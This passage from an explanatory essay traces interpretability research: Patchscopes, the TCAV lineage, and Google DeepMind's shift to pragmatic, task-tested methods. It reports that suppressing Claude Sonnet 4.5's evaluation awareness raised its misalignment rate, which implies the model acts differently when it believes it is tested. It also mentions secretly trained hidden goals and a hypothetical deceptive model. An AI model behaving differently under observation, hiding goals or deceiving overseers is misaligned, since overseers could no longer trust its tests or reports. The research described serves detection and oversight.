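The descriptions were first of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and became descriptions of Alexander the Great only in later layers. The model seems to have started with "Great" and gradually built up the full name. In another test, the researchers tried to extract facts about people and things in 12 tasks. Their method needed no training examples, yet it did significantly better than linear probes on six tasks and about as well on five others.

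The method could also correct mistakes. On questions that required combining two facts, moving the result of the first step into the second gave the right answer 50% of the time, compared with 36% when the model wrote out its reasoning and 20% when it simply answered. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the second run may add knowledge, so the method doesn't prove that *h* contained everything in the description.

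Patchscopes (2024) gives two reasons for studying a model's activations: to explain its behaviour and to verify its "alignment with human values". A safety team could have given the second reason. But the method describes activations in ordinary language, which anyone can read, as TCAV's inventors had wanted.

Meanwhile, Google DeepMind's mechanistic team moved towards judging explanations by whether they are useful, the test Kim had long favoured. Smith and colleagues explained the change with an example from Anthropic, whose researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being evaluated. Steering raised the model's misalignment rate in Anthropic's tests from 0% to about 8%. The researchers made the steering direction from a single pair of prompts.

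They didn't know how the model recognized a test, but they understood enough to get a more informative result. This closely resembles Kim's chain saw. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) said that the ambition to understand models almost completely had contributed nothing to this success. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", the simple tool that Google's researchers had used in TCAV.

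The team also changed how it measured progress. In early 2024 it judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations and how few features they needed. Smith and colleagues admit that they learned little from these measures about whether the autoencoders were useful. They now recommend testing a method on a concrete task, such as discovering a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. They think reverse engineering can continue, but that it should have to pass the same kind of test.

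Doshi-Velez and Kim had given a similar warning in 2017. They distinguished three ways to evaluate an explanation: with real users on their real task, with people on a simpler task, or with a formula and no people. A formula takes little effort to use, but they thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that it measured something worthwhile. Researchers had adopted the scores for sparse autoencoders without that step. Google DeepMind's team may well have learned the lesson from its own disappointments rather than from the 2017 paper.

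People still disagree somewhat about what counts as useful. Smith and colleagues want the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well, and they prefer work that could become useful within about ten years. In a comment on their post, one reader objected that this kind of planning discourages important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements.

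Kim's recent work has a different emphasis. Kim and colleagues' 2025 proposal for learning about models through conversation treated human understanding as valuable in itself, not just as a way to fix a model. They feared that people, especially those without technical training, would fall behind as models improved. Nanda was a co-author, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* appeared under his name later that year. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists both Kim and Nanda under pragmatic interpretability, but the list is loose and also includes the philosopher David Chalmers.

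The same proposal suggests how the two approaches might work together. In a hypothetical example that Kim and colleagues call "open-model surgery", researchers would change a model's activations while asking it to explain what was happening, much as surgeons talk to a patient during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanation consistent with evidence from inside its network.
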